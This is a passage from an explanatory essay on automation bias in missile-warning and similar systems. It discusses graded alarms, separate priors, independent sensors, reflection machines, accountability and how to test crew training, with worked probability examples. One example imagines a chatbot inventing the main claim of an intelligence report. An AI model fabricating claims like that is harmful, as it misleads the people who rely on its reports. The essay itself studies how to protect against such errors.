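An officer who sees the software's label first may look only for evidence that fits it, or not look at all. If she has to record her own judgement before seeing the label, she must examine the raw data, and any disagreement with the software becomes visible. If she would notice 40% of attacks in the raw data, the software catches 50%, and they miss attacks independently, together they will catch 70%.

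All the West Point cadets answered before they saw any advice, so their results cannot show whether answering first helped. Fogliato and colleagues compared answering before and after seeing an AI's advice in *Who Goes First?* (2022), with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer seems to have made them more attached to it, which counters automation bias but could cause algorithm aversion.

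In that experiment the extra step did not lengthen the task. In missile warning, it might take up much of the time a crew has before it must report. The step also requires raw data that a person can interpret, and because attacks are so rare, an officer would be more likely to miss one in those data (the low-prevalence effect). She could practise on inserted tests, but that would take up more of her time.

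### Graded alarms and separate probabilities

A detector with a single alarm sounds the same siren for a reading just over the threshold as for one far above it, so the alarm doesn't show how strong the evidence is. A graded alarm has two or more levels, which lets operators respond differently to weak and strong evidence.

Suppose engineers give the imaginary detector a strong alarm at its original threshold, which produces 100 false alarms in 100,000 days and catches 50% of attacks. They add a weak alarm for readings between that threshold and a lower one. The weak alarm produces another 900 false alarms and catches a further 28% of attacks. The table compares the graded alarm with a single alarm at the lower threshold.

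| What the crew hears | Chance of attack in peacetime | Chance of attack in a crisis (10% beforehand) |
|---|---|---|
| Graded alarm: silence | 2 in a million | 2.4% |
| Graded alarm: weak | 0.03% | 78% |
| Graded alarm: strong | 0.5% | 98% |
| Single alarm at the lower threshold | 0.08% | 90% |

In 2014 Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey compared graded and single alarms in an experiment where people also had a second task. With graded alarms, people trusted the system more, complied more with its alarms and performed better on both tasks.

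Graded alarms could still do harm in a warning centre. The crew would hear a weak alarm about once every 110 days, and every one would probably be false. After a few years they might stop taking weak alarms seriously. But in a crisis, the same weak alarm would mean an attack was more likely than not.

A display could prevent that mistake by showing the prior separately from the strength of the sensor evidence. For a weak alarm in a crisis, it would show a prior of 10% and that such an alarm is about 31 times as likely during an attack as without one. Suppose the prior came from an intelligence report, and the officer then learns that a chatbot invented the report's main claim. She can replace the 10% with the peacetime prior and see that the chance of attack, given the alarm, is about 0.03%. If the display showed only the combined result, 78%, she could not tell how much of it depended on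 the false report.

Separate figures also help prevent double counting. An officer who sees "78%" and thinks it comes from the sensor alone may raise it further because of the crisis, which the software has already taken into account. With separate figures, however, she has to combine two numbers under pressure, which many people do badly. Software could do the arithmetic and show all three figures, but she might then look only at the combined one.

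Giving people better information does not always improve their decisions. Knocton and colleagues found that novice mine hunters trusted their aid more when they knew its false-alarm rate, but did not find mines more accurately. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which explanations of an AI's advice did not consistently stop people from accepting wrong advice, and sometimes made them accept it more often.

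### A second, independent sensor

No display can reveal an error if all the information comes from one faulty source. A second sensor can, provided it fails for different reasons. In peacetime, one alarm from the imaginary detector multiplies the odds of an attack by 500, which raises the chance from 10 in a million to about 0.5%. If a second detector with the same error rates also sounds, and their errors are independent, the odds become:

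0.00001 × 500 × 500 = 2.5

The chance of an attack is then 2.5 / 3.5, or about 71%.

This result depends heavily on the detectors failing independently. Suppose a tenth of each detector's false alarms come from a fault that sets off both, such as a bad circuit in the computer that relays their messages. Two independent false alarms coincide about once in a million days, but the shared fault sets off both detectors about once in 10,000 days, so it causes nearly all double false alarms.

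| False alarms that the two detectors share | Chance of attack when both sound in peacetime |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| 1 in 100 | 19% |
| 1 in 10 | 2.4% |
| All, because both displays repeat one sensor | 0.5% |

Even data from satellites and radars may pass through the same software or communications equipment, and the fault of June 1980 was in the communications equipment. To get the benefit of two sensors, engineers have to keep their data separate until it reaches the person who compares it. That requires paying for two sets of equipment, and the crew has to deal with more disagreements between the sensors.

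Those disagreements are easy to misread. Suppose that in the crisis described above, with a 10% chance of attack beforehand, one detector sounds and the other stays silent. The alarm multiplies the odds by 500 and the silence halves them, so the chance of attack is still about 97%. A commander who required both detectors to sound would dismiss this warning. Under that rule, the pair would catch only 25% of attacks, half as many as either detector alone.

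Waiting for a second sensor also takes time, because radars detect an intercontinental missile several minutes after satellites do. Falcone and colleagues therefore support "decide under attack", a policy proposed by the retired American admiral James Winnefeld. After a warning, the president could order a delayed retaliation and cancel it if the warning proved false. The order would still be carried out if he died or lost contact with his forces. This would give him less reason to act on the first report, and officers could wait for other sensors or for confirmation that weapons had landed.

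Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy might send convincing false signals to several sensors, provoke the delayed order and then cut communications so that nobody could cancel it. They think the delay and alternative means of communication would make this unlikely. The policy also assumes that enough American weapons would survive a first strike, which they believe would happen.

### Making users justify their agreement

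Even with two good sensors, an officer can approve the software's conclusion without considering the data from either. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest two ways to make this harder. A *reflection machine* is software that shows the user questions about a recommendation before she acts on it, such as what else could explain the evidence or which facts the recommendation leaves out. A *defeater* is a signal in the system that gives the user a reason to doubt its output. It can be a warning that the data may be unreliable (an undercutting defeater) or evidence for a different conclusion (a rebutting defeater).

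For an AI-generated intelligence report about a ship's cargo, an undercutting defeater might be that two of the report's sources repeat the same leak. A rebutting defeater might be that ordinary factories also buy the pumps on the manifest. A reflection machine might ask the analyst which original document mentions a weapons programme. Any of these could prompt her to recheck the sources.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue for these tools but did not test them. They accept that reflection machines need time, so the tools suit an analyst who has an afternoon better than a crew that has a few minutes. Users may also come to answer the machines' questions mechanically. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest varying the questions and adapting them to the user's answers, perhaps with a language model, but they warn that exchanges between the user and the model could gradually become superficial. Too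 many defeaters would overload users or lead them to ignore the warnings.

A reflection machine could also have faults. Jovchevski and colleagues think people are less likely to overtrust it because it asks questions instead of stating facts. But questions can also influence people. If the software repeatedly asks an officer whether a satellite might have mistaken sunlight for a missile, she may come to think this likely.

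Showing operators evidence against an alarm could be dangerous in missile warning if that evidence is badly chosen. Suppose the display responds to every satellite alarm with the message "no radar confirmation". In the first minutes this would be true of a real intercontinental attack as well as a false alarm, so it would not be evidence against an attack, but the officer might still dismiss the alarm because of it. Designers should therefore present the absence of radar detections as contrary evidence only once the radars would have detected a real attack.

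There is better experimental support for holding people accountable. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which Skitka and colleagues held some participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer omission and commission errors than those accountable only for a tracking task or for nothing. So commanders need to choose carefully what they hold a crew accountable for, because crews praised for fast reports may check less.

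Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger found in 1989 that accountability can lead people to give too much weight to irrelevant details. If an officer has to justify agreeing with the system but not disagreeing with it, rejecting an alarm also becomes the easier choice. A fairer rule would require the same short explanation for either decision.

### International commitments

Governments have begun to make commitments about automation bias. In their paper on the West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues quote two texts, including the US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), which nearly 60 countries supported by October 2024. It says states should train the people who use or approve the use of military AI to understand its capabilities and limitations, so that they can make sound judgements and reduce the risk of automation bias.

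The other text is a provisional draft from the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, dated May 2025. Under it, states would take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". This covers more than training, since a state could also comply by changing a display or adding a sensor. But any agreement the talks produce may not cover software that only reports whether an attack is under way, because the talks are about weapons.

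Neither passage specifies how much training is enough or how a state should measure the result. A government could meet the Declaration's wording with a lecture on the limits of AI. In the life-support experiment, 80% of the students were unprepared for the first missed fault despite a warning of that kind. A more useful commitment would require states to test crews with simulated misses and false alarms and record the crews' responses. States might agree to run such tests but would probably keep the results secret, because they could show an enemy what a crew tends to miss.

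### Evidence from serving operators

Among these measures, inserted tests have the most evidence from people doing their ordinary jobs. According to Becker and colleagues, airports that adopted threat image projection detected more threats than airports that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. But the airports that adopted it may also differ in staff or equipment. The performance data are classified, so outside researchers can't check how much the tests help or which settings work best.

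The other evidence comes mainly from students and short experiments. There seems to be no published trial of any of these measures on missile-warning crews.

The experiments also do not establish how often the measures would lead operators to reject correct warnings. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that an aid's failures influenced people more strongly than its successes did, so a few staged failures might outweigh a long and deserved good record. The participants in Tao's experiment who saw the AI fail once may simply have learned to ignore its alarms.

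A change in behaviour that helps in peacetime can do harm in a crisis. Suppose training reduces the share of the imaginary detector's false alarms that a crew believes from 20% to 5%, but also reduces the share of true alarms it believes from 95% to 80%. In 100,000 peacetime days, the crew will act on about 15 fewer false alarms and dismiss, on average, 0.075 more real attacks. The training is worthwhile if dismissing a real attack does less than 200 times as much harm as acting on a false alarm.

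In 1,000 crises, each with a 10% chance of attack, the detector will sound for about 50 real attacks and give about one false alarm. Training will lead the crew to act on 0.14 fewer false alarms and dismiss 7.5 more real attacks, on average. The training is then worthwhile only if acting on a false alarm does more than about 55 times as much harm as dismissing a real attack.

To find out whether training has this effect, exercise writers need to include true alarms that look doubtful, such as a small attack or one that only a single sensor detects. If they count only how many false alarms a crew rejects, a crew that rejects every alarm will get a perfect score.
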